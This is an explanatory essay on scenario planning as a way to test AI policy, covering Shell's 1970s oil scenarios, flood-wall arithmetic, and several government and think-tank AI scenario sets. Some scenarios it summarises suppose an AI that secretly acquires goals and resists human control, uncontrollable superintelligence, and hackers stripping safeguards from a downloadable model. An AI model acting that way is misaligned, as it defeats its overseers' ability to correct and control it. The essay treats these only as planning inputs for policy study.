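# Scenario planning as a test of AI policy, and its record in defence, intelligence and climate work

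## What scenario planning is and where it came from

Scenario planning is a way of making long-term decisions when the future is uncertain. Planners write several different, plausible accounts of the future, ask how each option would turn out in each account, and change the options that do badly before committing to them. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and climate bodies use versions of it, and researchers have begun to apply it to government policy on advanced artificial intelligence.

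A riverside town is deciding how high to build a flood wall. The right height depends on how much heavier the rain gets, how much upstream farmland is built on, and whether the town grows. A scenario is a coherent account of one way these things could go, which planners use to think through the decision, not to predict the future. In one scenario, housing estates replace the farms, rainwater runs off the new roads into the river, insurers leave after two bad winters, and by 2060 half the shops are shut. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, lists the usual tests: a scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision, and a challenge to what decision-makers already expect. Plausible means only that it can happen. The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure, so two that differ only by ten centimetres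 of water would count as one.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, such as "there is a 30 per cent chance that the river tops four metres before 2050", and people can later mark it right or wrong. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for policy officials from the British Government Office for Science, uses the term mostly for projecting past trends forward on a fixed view of how the whole system works, which makes forecasts less reliable over longer periods. Pierre Wack, who had led the scenario work at Shell, made a sharper criticism in *Scenarios* (1985). He argued that forecasts are usually about right because the world usually changes slowly, but that they fail at the big turns, when people need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts put American growth for 1982 at 2.1 per cent, but the economy shrank by 1.8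 per cent.

In a policy stress test, which some planners call wind-tunnelling, the town checks each option (a low wall, a high wall, or a flood meadow with no wall) against each scenario in the set. In a wargame, people play opposing sides and the outcome depends on their choices. The town doesn't need a wargame to plan for the river alone, because the river doesn't make choices. It needs one when it considers the village on the far bank, which may build higher if the town's wall pushes floodwater across.

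Scenario planning is most useful under deep uncertainty, when decision-makers cannot agree on probabilities, on how the system works, or on how to value outcomes. Rainfall comes close to this. *Accounting for the effects of climate change*, the UK government's guidance for officials who appraise public projects, gives an example in which extreme daily rainfall rises by the 2080s by 20 per cent if the world warms by 2°C and by 70 per cent if it warms by 4°C. A flood wall built for the average of those figures would be needlessly expensive at 2°C and too low at 4°C. AI is a starker case. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI governance, points to a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records argued for months about the risk of human extinction from AI, and neither side changed the other's view much. The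 group still wants forecasts, and it expects scenarios to help find the right questions to forecast.

### What it is worth to wait

Most decisions do not need this much effort. A town can change a bad bus timetable in the spring, but it cannot recover the money spent on a flood wall or simply make an ordinary low wall taller.

Suppose there are two possible futures, mild and severe, and that within twenty years the town will know which one it is in. The prices here are invented. A low wall costs £10m, and in the severe future floods then do £40m of damage. A high wall costs £24m and holds in both. There is also a low wall on extra-wide foundations, which costs £13m and which the town can raise later for another £14m. Guthrie (2023), in *Simplified real options analysis for climate change adaptation*, advises policymakers to minimise total cost to society, meaning the money they spend on adapting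 plus the losses the community suffers from the weather. On that measure the totals are:

| Option | Mild future | Severe future |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | £10m | £50m |
| High wall | £24m | £24m |
| Low wall on wide foundations | £13m | £27m |

If the two futures are equally likely, the low wall costs £30m on average, the high wall £24m and the wall on wide foundations £20m. Without the £3m for the foundations themselves, the last option would average £10m plus half of £14m, or £17m. The high wall is the cheapest option that commits the town today, so being able to decide later is worth the £7m difference, and the town can buy it for £3m.

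The wide foundations have the best average result for any probability of the severe future between about 12 and 78 per cent, not only at even odds, so two hydrologists who disagree badly about the climate could still agree on the wall. The town can also compare the options without odds by looking at regret, which is the gap, in a given scenario, between an option's result and the result of the best option for that scenario. Regret reaches £26m for the low wall and £14m for the high wall, but never exceeds £3m for the wall on wide foundations. Planners call such a choice a robust option, meaning that it does acceptably in most or all scenarios, though it may be best in none.

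The danger of waiting is that the flood may come first. If the odds are still even, and the severe future carries a more than one-in-five chance of a £40m flood before the town has raised its wall, the town should build the high wall now because it is cheaper on average. Before delaying, the planners therefore have to check that they will learn something useful and have time to act on it.

Economists call the formal version of this calculation real options analysis, and the UK government recommends it for long-lived projects. The government also warns that the technique may be too simple for some cases of deep climate uncertainty. The reason is clear from the arithmetic above, which requires a list of futures and the cost of each option in them. Scenario writers took on the job of supplying the futures.

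### From RAND to Shell

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the American military, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, a screenwriter he knew, suggested calling them scenarios, a term from the film business, according to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and took the technique to large companies. With Anthony Wiener he defined a scenario as an invented chain of events that draws attention to what causes what, and to the moments when somebody has to decide. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) notes that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of the practice in France at the same time. The Americans came to attach probabilities to their futures, and the French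 came to ask which future ought to happen. Shell's planners asked only that a story be plausible.

Shell had its own forecasting system, a 1965 computer model called Unified Planning Machinery. It looked six years ahead, but oil projects ran longer than that, and Wack said it assumed a familiar world of "more of the same". In 1967 Wack and another Shell planner, Ted Newland, joined an exercise on the year 2000 that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. Wack then tried the method at Shell's French company, where he built four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open its oil market. The scenarios were useless for decisions because each suggested an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted.

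Wack's remedy was to separate uncertain outcomes from the coming effects of events that had already happened. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the flood will predictably reach Rishikesh in two days and Benares several days later. Shell's planners looked for similarly predictable effects in oil by studying each producing country. Iran's reserves would soon begin to shrink, so its government would want higher prices more than higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. No country had both the reserves to meet the world's growing demand and a need for that much money. The planners concluded that a sharp price rise was coming and that only its date, its size and the response to it were uncertain.

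In September 1972, Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios to the company's top management. The A family assumed an oil supply disruption around 1975, when the companies' price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The B family was meant to discredit the managers' optimism. One of its scenarios, "three miracles", described what business as usual would require: huge finds in every oil province at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves to suit buyers, and no war or accident while nobody had spare capacity. The oil embargo began in the autumn of 1973.

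### What Shell did with them

Wack told the managers who found and pumped oil that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and the managers who refined and sold it that their business was about to become a low-growth industry. The clearest change came in refining. Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *Case study*, describe the "upgrading policy" of Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries. Coal or gas can replace heavy fuel oil, but nothing could then replace petrol in a car. Choufoer therefore proposed building more cracking plants, which are expensive but turn heavy products into light ones and are very profitable when crude prices are high. He already had this idea, and the scenarios gave him support for it. Shell also cut waste and gave its national companies more freedom to respond in their own way. Its finances were weak in the late 1960s but improved until it and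 Exxon led the industry.

Shell (2013) later described its decision makers as "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it", but much of the evidence is less flattering. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, went back through the scenario books and reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest price in the January 1973 set was $6.15 a barrel. Kleiner's account in strategy+business has the planners warning of $10, and gives a price of $13 by 1975. Jefferson's figure is safer because it comes from the document itself. By that figure, Shell's planners were right that the price would rise but badly underestimated how far.

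Kleiner writes that everyone in the industry, not only Shell, knew the old order in the Arab world was ending, and that nobody was prepared to do anything about it. If so, Shell's advantage had to come from acting on that knowledge, but by Wack's own account no more than a third of its critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios after the 1972 presentations. The planners tried again in 1973 with a simpler set. It included two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock arrived five or fifteen years late, so that managers could measure the regret of preparing too early. Wack also gives five years as the typical time to bring a new oil facility into service, so little plant begun in response to the first warning can have opened before the embargo. Any value the scenarios had must therefore have come mostly from what Shell built, or declined to build, afterwards.

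Jefferson's recollections fit that reading. He recalls that the scenario team's influence on refining and chemicals was mainly "to cool ill-founded optimism for heavy investment". In 1981, when senior managers wanted a case for expanding the refineries, he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk Shell's European business out of the expansion. Yet an earlier scenario, in which coal and nuclear power took a larger share, had helped lead Shell to buy half of the reactor builder Gulf General Atomics in 1973, a costly venture that it left in 1981. Jefferson also faults Wack and Newland for missing the signs of the next Middle Eastern upheaval and the later fall in prices. He had argued with them as a colleague and says he foresaw both events, so some of his criticism continues an old quarrel. Wilkinson and Kupers, also formerly of Shell, agree that top management largely ignored the scenarios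 in the 1980s and that the company came close to ending the work at least three times.

The historian Jenny Andersson doubts that Shell's scenarios were mainly meant to anticipate shocks. Drawing on Wack's papers in Oxford, she argues in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that Shell used them to project an attractive future for oil when the producing countries and the environmental movement were both insisting that oil was limited. She calls the later management literature a "mythologization". Her argument and the planners' can both be true, since the same scenario can open a manager's mind and win over a minister, and Shell did present its scenarios to governments. A smaller but still useful success remains, which is that some managers held back from large, irreversible investments because they had taken a bad future seriously.

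### The procedure

The steps have changed little since. The town's planners first settle which decision they are making, by what date, and how many years ahead to look. They list what could affect the decision and pick out the critical uncertainties, the factors that matter greatly to it and whose outcome nobody knows. They combine these into a handful of scenarios (GO-Science suggests four) and score every option in every scenario. Where an option fails, they look for the load-bearing assumption, one whose failure would force the plan to change, such as the belief that the farmland upstream will stay farmland. They repair the plan around it, perhaps with those wide foundations. Then they choose signposts to monitor, which are observable events or measurements showing that an assumption is failing or that one scenario is becoming more likely. For some signposts they also set a trigger, a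 level fixed in advance at which an agreed action must follow. For example, the council raises the wall if the winter peak averages more than 3.5 metres over five years. GO-Science allows several weeks and ten to twenty people for developing scenarios and testing options against them, or a single day for a quick test against existing scenarios.

This spreads the planners' attention thinly, because three options and four scenarios make twelve combinations, and each may get only an hour's thought. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed narratives about advanced AI, instead uses what it calls scenario scrutiny, which means taking one proposal and writing out, step by step, a plausible future in which it works. For the town, that would mean following the expandable wall year by year and working out who reads the river gauge, which council provides £14m in 2045, and whether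 the houses that back onto the wall by then leave room for the diggers. Planners assessing twelve combinations would probably not notice the problem with the houses. But a single story in which the wall is raised in time would not let the town compare it with the high wall, or see how the plan fares if the flood arrives in 2035.

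## Setting the question and building the scenarios

A scenario can only test a clearly stated decision. "How should the town prepare for floods?" is too vague. "Should the council approve a wall in March, for no more than £24m, that will keep the river out of the high street until 2060?" specifies who decides, what they are choosing, by when, and what counts as success.

Who decides matters most, because it determines what is an option and what belongs in the scenarios. The council chooses the height of the wall, so the height is an option. The county decides whether developers may build on the farmland upstream, so for the council that decision belongs in the scenarios. If the county hired the same planners, allowing building there would become an option and they would need different scenarios. The deadline limits what anyone can learn before choosing. Writing down a definition of success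 early stops councillors from changing it once they see which wall does badly.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins by defining success. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems in the US government, wrote the essay for Foreign Affairs, and the website Kritik Bakış reprinted it. They want Washington to use AI to strengthen national security, broadly shared prosperity and democratic values, but they do not rank these aims. In one of their scenarios, the United States might mobilise something like a new Manhattan Project, with military secrecy and wider powers over industry. Officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same policy in that scenario, depending on whether they put security or democratic values first.

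Changing the question also changes which uncertainties matter. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for officials across the British government, gives the Department of Health and Social Care as an example. The department assumed advanced AI would exist and asked how the health and care system would deploy it, govern it and capture its value. It therefore kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. That suits a department worried about being overwhelmed, but the test cannot show what happens to a hospital that reorganises itself around AI that then stops improving.

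### Sorting the drivers

Planners next list the drivers, the factors that could change how the decision turns out, and judge how much each matters to the decision and how uncertain its outcome is. A driver that matters but is fairly predictable, such as the ageing of the town's population, goes into every scenario as background. Planners drop any driver that hardly matters, however uncertain it is. The remaining drivers, which are both important and uncertain, are called critical uncertainties, and the scenarios differ only in these.

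In 2023, officials preparing the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) treated four developments as background: the most advanced models would keep improving, a few companies would stay at or near the front, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and machine learning would spread further into everyday services. They then identified 27 uncertainties through research and workshops and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

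A drawback of grouping factors is that those in the same group may change independently. In 2023 GO-Science included the effect of AI on jobs in the uncertainty about AI use. By 2026 it had separated the two on the advice of reviewers, since people can use AI everywhere without losing their jobs to it.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, added a test of causal independence. It began with 25 factors and cut them to nine by removing those that mainly act through another factor or mainly follow from one. It dropped public backlash, which would matter chiefly by slowing development or helping to bring about a treaty, and job losses, which depend largely on how well AI can work alone. The Centre also defined each remaining factor precisely enough to be answered with a yes or no. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole AI research and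 development process at least threefold.

The British officials gave job losses their own axis, and the Centre did not. Both choices are defensible, because a labour ministry most needs to vary job losses, while a treaty negotiator can treat them as a consequence. But the Centre's scenarios are a poor test of a retraining scheme, because the scheme depends on how many jobs are lost and the scenarios do not treat that as a separate uncertainty.

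### Crossing two factors, or many

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is the two-by-two matrix. Planners take two critical uncertainties, give each two outcomes and write a story for each of the four combinations. The town might combine heavy or moderate rain with a built-up or open valley. Four stories are quick to write and easy to remember. But anything else that varies has to be fitted into them, and if the insurers leave only in the stories with heavy rain, the planners cannot tell whether the rain or the insurers' departure ruined the high street.

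Each further two-way factor doubles the number of combinations, so Sullivan and Feldman, who stop at three, get eight worlds. The first factor is whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning systems that far outpace people and can improve themselves, or level off for a long period with uneven abilities. The second is whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and the third is whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems or waiting to imitate them. Each factor is included because changing it changes the advice. If AI levels off, China races and copying is hard, they recommend export controls to slow China down. If copying is easy instead, the controls bring less benefit and might harm the effort to spread American systems abroad.

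Morphological analysis can handle more factors. Planners list the possible outcomes of each factor, cross them all, and remove the inconsistent combinations. They judge the factors in pairs, so they do not have to read every combination. The Centre's nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations but only 36 pairs of factors. Each pair has four possible outcomes, which makes 144 judgements. Ruling out one of those outcomes removes the 128 combinations that contain it.

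This makes the method fast but a little risky. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out scenarios in which the American and Chinese governments escalate an AI race without automated AI research, because it judged that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. That one judgement removes a quarter of all the futures. A reader who thinks governments race out of fear, whatever the laboratories have achieved, would want to keep those futures.

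### Searching for the failures

Both methods produce scenarios before anybody has looked closely at a policy, whereas a computer search starts from the policy. Analysts simulate it in thousands of futures, mark the ones in which it fails, and look for the conditions those failures share. The best-known version is robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) want governments to apply its principles to AI emergencies.

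Suppose, with invented numbers, that the town's river now peaks at 3 metres. Each 1 per cent rise in extreme rainfall adds 2 centimetres to the peak, and each 1 per cent of the farmland that developers build on adds 1 centimetre. The town is considering a wall of 4.5 metres. A computer draws 10,000 futures in which extreme rainfall rises by 0 to 80 per cent, developers build on 0 to 100 per cent of the farmland, and the town's population grows by 0 to 100 per cent. The river tops the wall in about 3,750 of them.

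The program then looks for simple rules that pick out those failures. It discards population, which does not affect the water. The rule "rainfall rises by more than 50 per cent" also covers about 3,750 futures, and the wall fails in 79 per cent of them. Adding "and developers take more than half of the farmland" leaves about 1,875 futures. The wall fails in all of these, but they make up only half of the failures. The planners must choose between a rule that catches more of the failures and one that gives no false alarms.

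Either way, they include the scenario because it breaks this particular wall, and they would get a different one for a wall of another height. The search needs a model that turns assumptions into results. River engineers have such models, but nobody has an agreed one for how a licensing law would affect a race between AI companies. People built all the AI scenario sets below by choosing and combining factors by hand.

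### The British scenarios of 2023 and 2026

In 2023 the officials gave each of their five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which they admitted was unrealistically simple. This produced 32 combinations. They tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the ones they found diverse and interesting enough, and five remained. The officials wrote these up in full, scoring each uncertainty from 1 to 5 to restore the detail lost by using only two outcomes. They consulted more than 70 experts but worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit that November, and GO-Science warned that they might have missed some evidence.

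Scenarios chosen by vote may each be a good story without forming a good set. High global cooperation featured in half of the 32 combinations, but the five winning scenarios scored 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for it. Departments that tested policies on these five scenarios therefore never tested them in a cooperative world.

GO-Science published five scenarios in June 2026. Officials rewrote four from the 2023 set and added one, Augmented Growth. Six uncertainties with five scores each give 15,625 possible combinations.

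| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(The narrative for Slow Burn gives it 3 for access, but an annex gives it 2.)

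The scores are relative, and even a 1 for capability means AI in 2030 that writes nearly all code and is well ahead of the systems of 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and legal, social and safety concerns keep AI tightly constrained. Open Frontier has the same capability, but models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, giving both businesses and criminals cheap tools. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people still supervise it, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, two American companies control the same technology, and British unemployment is at recession levels. In Take-Off, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task, and one of them has secretly acquired goals that lead it to resist human control.

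Adoption is 4 or 5 in Take-Off and in both scenarios with middling capability. GO-Science concedes that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if laws, habits or a shortage of access got in the way. The 2023 set had such a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the officials merged it into Take-Off. The new set therefore can't test how a subsidy for companies that adopt AI would fare if the technology were excellent and firms still would not use it. The older set also had a highly capable future with a 4 for safety, and the new one has none.

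### Why the government is missing, and the odds

Both British sets leave out anything the UK government might do. Officials want to use them to test policies, and a scenario in which ministers had already dealt with the problem would hide a policy's effect. GO-Science called the 2023 scenarios "policy off" and agreed that nobody should expect the government to do nothing until 2030. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need policy, so every scenario was difficult, and officials deliberately left out any mostly benign future. Three years later they added the Augmented Growth scenario for balance.

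Neither set gives likelihoods for its scenarios. GO-Science puts such estimates outside the scope of the work and argues that more data or calculation cannot settle this kind of uncertainty. The scenarios also overlap, and the real future may mix them or move from one to another, so a 30 per cent chance of Slow Burn would have no clear meaning. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each path seriously.

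Sullivan and Feldman disagree. They tell policymakers to choose the world they think most likely as a base case, test each proposal there, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. Intelligence agencies would watch for movement along the three axes and revise the odds. The disagreement matters most when precautions are expensive. If an action is cheap and helps in most scenarios, as the wide foundations did for the town, officials can take it without knowing the odds. If it costs a great deal and helps in only one scenario, somebody has to judge how likely that scenario is, and officials who aren't given odds will rely on their own private estimates. It seems better to write the scenarios first and argue about the odds afterwards, since readers are unlikely to read a scenario labelled 5 per cent with much care.

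### The other AI sets

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its scenarios along two axes, a simpler scheme than the one used to build them. The axes are whether AI research begins to speed itself up and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. The five futures are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. In Plateau, a leading company makes one last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending the run disappoints, investors flee, and society settles down with modest, useful tools. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, hackers strip out its safeguards, and ransomware cripples shops and town halls. Because the endings split on the result of one training run, planners have a single event to watch for, which five unconnected stories would not give them.

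Canada's scenarios came out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, for about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five speeds of AI progress with two degrees of human control and three numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). They chose five of the 30 combinations: a stall, a "precarious precipice" just short of human-level AI, two or more controllable superintelligences, a single controllable one, and superintelligence that nobody controls.

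They explain why they chose these scenarios, which is rare in scenario sets. They favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them. They skipped AI at roughly human level because they expect it to turn into superintelligence almost at once. They kept the controllable superintelligences, although they think human control highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it, which is a good reason to include an improbable scenario. But they include no uncontrollable system below superintelligence, whereas in the British Open Frontier scenario rogue AI systems cause serious damage at the lowest capability score. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight body, adds four more scenarios.

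The sets agree about some uncertainties and part company over others:

| What varies | GO-Science, 2026 | Centre for Future Generations | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Sullivan and Feldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI becomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many can build it, or copy it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether people can control it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rivalry between states | Yes | Yes | No | China only |
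| How widely people use it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Effect on jobs | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the four varies how well a government can carry out its policy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set aside public officials' ability to understand the latest AI, along with pandemics, trade crises and environmental crises. GO-Science suggests that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to heavy government intervention, which its scenarios leave out. A law that needs two hundred expert inspectors could pass in all of these futures and still fail because the regulator cannot hire them.

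### How a set goes wrong

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency used 15 National Planning Scenarios to draw up a national list of the capabilities that emergency services needed. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. If planners count the scenarios in which a capability helps, one that is useful only against terrorists can score 12, while one that is useful only in natural disasters can score 3 at most. Checking the scenarios one at a time would not reveal this problem, because each may be plausible.

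Mengesha and colleagues doubt that anyone can avoid bias entirely, so they try to make it visible. For each of four threats (AI-assisted biological attack, AI-assisted cyberattack, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power), they declare in advance three axes with two values each, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Axes they did not declare can still bias the result, as can their rule of choosing the more severe of two scenarios that fit the same combination. When they compared their collection with the British set, every scenario fitted at least two of the five worlds, but most were closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn.

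The Centre for Future Generations made a similar choice for a different reason. It left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and cause no large-scale harm, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. It did not consider the omitted futures unlikely. Leaving them out biases any test of a ban on releasing such models in the ban's favour, because those are the futures in which a ban would look like a mistake.

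A less obvious failure is that when planners write a slow, a medium and a fast future, readers tend to treat the medium one as the forecast and plan for it alone. The 2026 British set runs some risk of this, because its middle level of capability assumes that current trends continue, and its most pleasant scenario, Augmented Growth, is at that level. Transformation Economy is a good defence, because it combines the same technology with a far worse economy, so the middle level contains more than one future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota guard against the same mistake by making their middle scenario unstable, with superintelligence one scientific advance away. The eight American worlds have no middle scenario, but readers could easily come to treat a base case as the forecast in the same way.

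The hardest fault to spot is a scenario that already contains the policy under test. One of the Centre's nine factors is a binding AI safety agreement among at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China. A hospital trust can reasonably leave that factor to the scenarios, but this is useless to a foreign ministry considering whether to campaign for such a treaty, because the campaign has already succeeded in half of the combinations and failed in the other half. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention a version of their precipice in which governments jointly ban superintelligence and the world is prosperous and less precarious. They say such a ban would be hard to maintain, and a test of the ban would have to examine that difficulty.

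Scenarios built under the policy-off rule can still include policies that the decision-maker controls. In the Augmented Growth scenario, America's allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes countries, have agreed shared safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so it has already helped to negotiate standards that British officials might want to test. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge the same problem in their axes, since American export controls partly determine how hard it is for China to catch up. Planners can catch most of these cases by going back to the question, identifying who decides, and removing from the scenarios whatever that person controls.

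### Scenarios by computer

A workshop usually produces three to five stories, and repeating it whenever conditions change is impractical. The Centre's experts and staff worked from August 2024 to April 2025, revising their stories as news made them outdated. Abdelwahed and colleagues therefore built Polyscene, a program that generates whole sets of stories. An analyst describes the actors, their goals, the possible events and the conditions each event needs. The program looks for every distinct outcome that a chain of events can reach within a fixed length, and returns one story for each. It does not rank the stories by likelihood, so it does not favour familiar futures.

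The researchers tested Polyscene on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, allowing chains of up to five events. Six countries make 15 pairs, which gives 32,768 possible combinations of wars. Polyscene returned eight scenarios, in which a total of five pairs went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each was the final event in one of the scenarios. If each war involved one pair, five pairs drawn at random would include all three about one time in 45. However, this comparison overstates the program's skill, because anyone who follows the news would do better than a random draw, and the researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had begun.

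The program thoroughly explores what the analyst described, but it cannot produce an event missing from the description. Undeclared axes therefore remain a danger, though the description is now in a file that other people can inspect and correct. A version for AI policy would need somebody to write down what laboratories and governments can do and when, which is much of what the experts disagree about. Language models are easier to use, since they will draft a scenario on any subject, but Abdelwahed and colleagues cite studies in which the drafts read smoothly but contradicted themselves or contained invented facts.

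Polyscene's other trial concerned a manufacturer that depends on parts shipped by sea. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included the March 2021 blockage and the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but missed the production stoppages of January 2024, which would have mattered most to the manufacturer.

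## Scoring policy options in every scenario

The simplest way to test policies against a set of scenarios is a table with a row for each option and a column for each scenario. People who know the subject put a short rating in each cell. *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), a blank form that British officials use, has room for four options and four scenarios, and its ratings are "robust", "modify" and "will not work".

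The workshop plan that goes with it, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), allows two hours and 25 minutes. The organiser spends five minutes on the aims, twenty on the scenarios, with a one-page handout for each, and ten explaining what each policy option is for. The participants then test the options for an hour. Ideally they split into four groups, one for each scenario, and each group judges every option in its own scenario. After a break, the groups report back for twenty minutes and everybody discusses the finished table for ten. They spend the last ten minutes choosing which options to take forward and what needs more work.

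With four options, a group has fifteen minutes for each cell. It must not change its scenario to make a policy look better. A group that likes a licensing law, for example, may be tempted to imagine a better-funded regulator in a scenario where nobody can enforce the law. Splitting up by scenario also means that nobody follows a single option through all four scenarios until the last half hour, when the groups may find that what one scored "robust" another would have scored "modify".

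The workshop plan uses the label "redundant" where the blank form uses "will not work", but the two labels describe different results. A flood wall is redundant in a dry future, and the town has wasted its money. If the river tops the wall, the wall has not worked, and the town also loses its high street. Planners who use one label for both results cannot tell a wasteful option from a dangerous one.

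The Environment Agency, which monitors England's rivers, air and land, tried the method on its plans for future monitoring, such as collecting live data from networks of sensors. *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a two-hour workshop for 21 people from the agency and other government bodies. They split into four groups, each with a facilitator and a note-taker, and each group tested two of the agency's plans in two scenarios. Before choosing a label, participants wrote down what would help the plan, what would block it, what success would look like and what event might force a change. These written reasons are probably more useful than the labels, because a later reader can argue with them. Afterwards the agency sorted its plans into those to carry out and those to modify. But it had borrowed its scenarios from a project on wireless networks, and they differed in how fast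 the technology advanced and how eagerly people took to digital life, so a sensor network could pass in all four and still fail because the agency could not afford to repair it.

### Forty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the Brussels think tank whose five futures run from Plateau to Take-off, applied a more elaborate version of this method to AI policy. For *AI Preparedness*, its staff looked for policies that would strengthen Europe in all five futures. They started with more than forty options, mostly from their earlier scenarios and from a study of Europe's position in AI that CFG researchers wrote with RAND Europe and several universities.

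Seven staff members independently scored each option's urgency, political prospects and difficulty of carrying out from 1 to 3. They also noted the futures in which the option would be especially valuable and those in which it might do harm, but didn't score it separately for each future. They then recorded how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their ten favourites. The study kept the twenty options that did well across the futures, with extra weight for confidence and votes. If three or more of the seven saw serious risks in particular futures, or thought an option's value depended heavily on which future arrived, the study flagged the option as potentially controversial but did not automatically remove it.

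Each surviving option has a note on how it fares in each scenario. For example, CFG proposes that Europe develop technology to check whether countries are keeping to an international AI agreement. It rates this essential in Arms Race and Diplomacy, important in Take-off, moderately valuable in Big AI and least urgent in Plateau. CFG labels six of the twenty options "very urgent": a single European capital market, government jobs for AI experts at close to industry pay, faster permits for computing centres, AI-powered cyber defence, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic safety science.

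CFG says its scores rest on expert judgement and are only indicative. A more serious weakness is that its staff assessed the options one at a time, so the scores do not capture how one option affects the value of another. CFG acknowledges this, yet it also tells governments not to adopt only some of the options, because a missing part undermines the whole. A publicly run European AI laboratory, for instance, would need the new computing centres. If CFG is right, a government with money for eight of the twenty options cannot tell from the scores which eight to fund.

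### Sixty-five capabilities for a crisis

Mengesha and colleagues scored something narrower, the capabilities a government needs in an AI emergency. They define a capability as an action paired with its target, such as containing a model that a company has already deployed. Their framework has 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, which makes 1,820 cells to fill.

Raters make five judgements about each capability in each scenario. Three are yes-or-no: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could use it in time without having prepared, and whether the response would fail without it because nothing else could do the job. The other two use three-point scales, one for how much the capability changes the outcome and one for how much harm it does in itself. Raters state their reasons before they score. The researchers chose coarse scales because they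 valued a reliable ranking more than fine distinctions between a few people's guesses.

A decision rule turns a table of ratings into a ranking. Mengesha and colleagues tried five such rules. Under each, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes. In the formulas below, *A* means the scenario creates a need, and *N* means there is no substitute. *E* is effectiveness, *X* is the harm the action does, and *S* is the severity of the scenario, each rated from 1 to 3.

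| Rule | The capability passes in a scenario if it | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | helps, without severe harm | *A*, *E* ≥ 2, *X* ≤ 2 |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe harm | *E* = 3, *X* ≤ 2 |
| Do no harm | helps, and costs only money and effort | *E* ≥ 2, *X* = 1 |
| No substitute | helps, and nothing can replace it | *N*, *E* ≥ 2 |
| Worst case | does the same in a scenario that threatens human survival | *N*, *E* ≥ 2, *S* = 3 |

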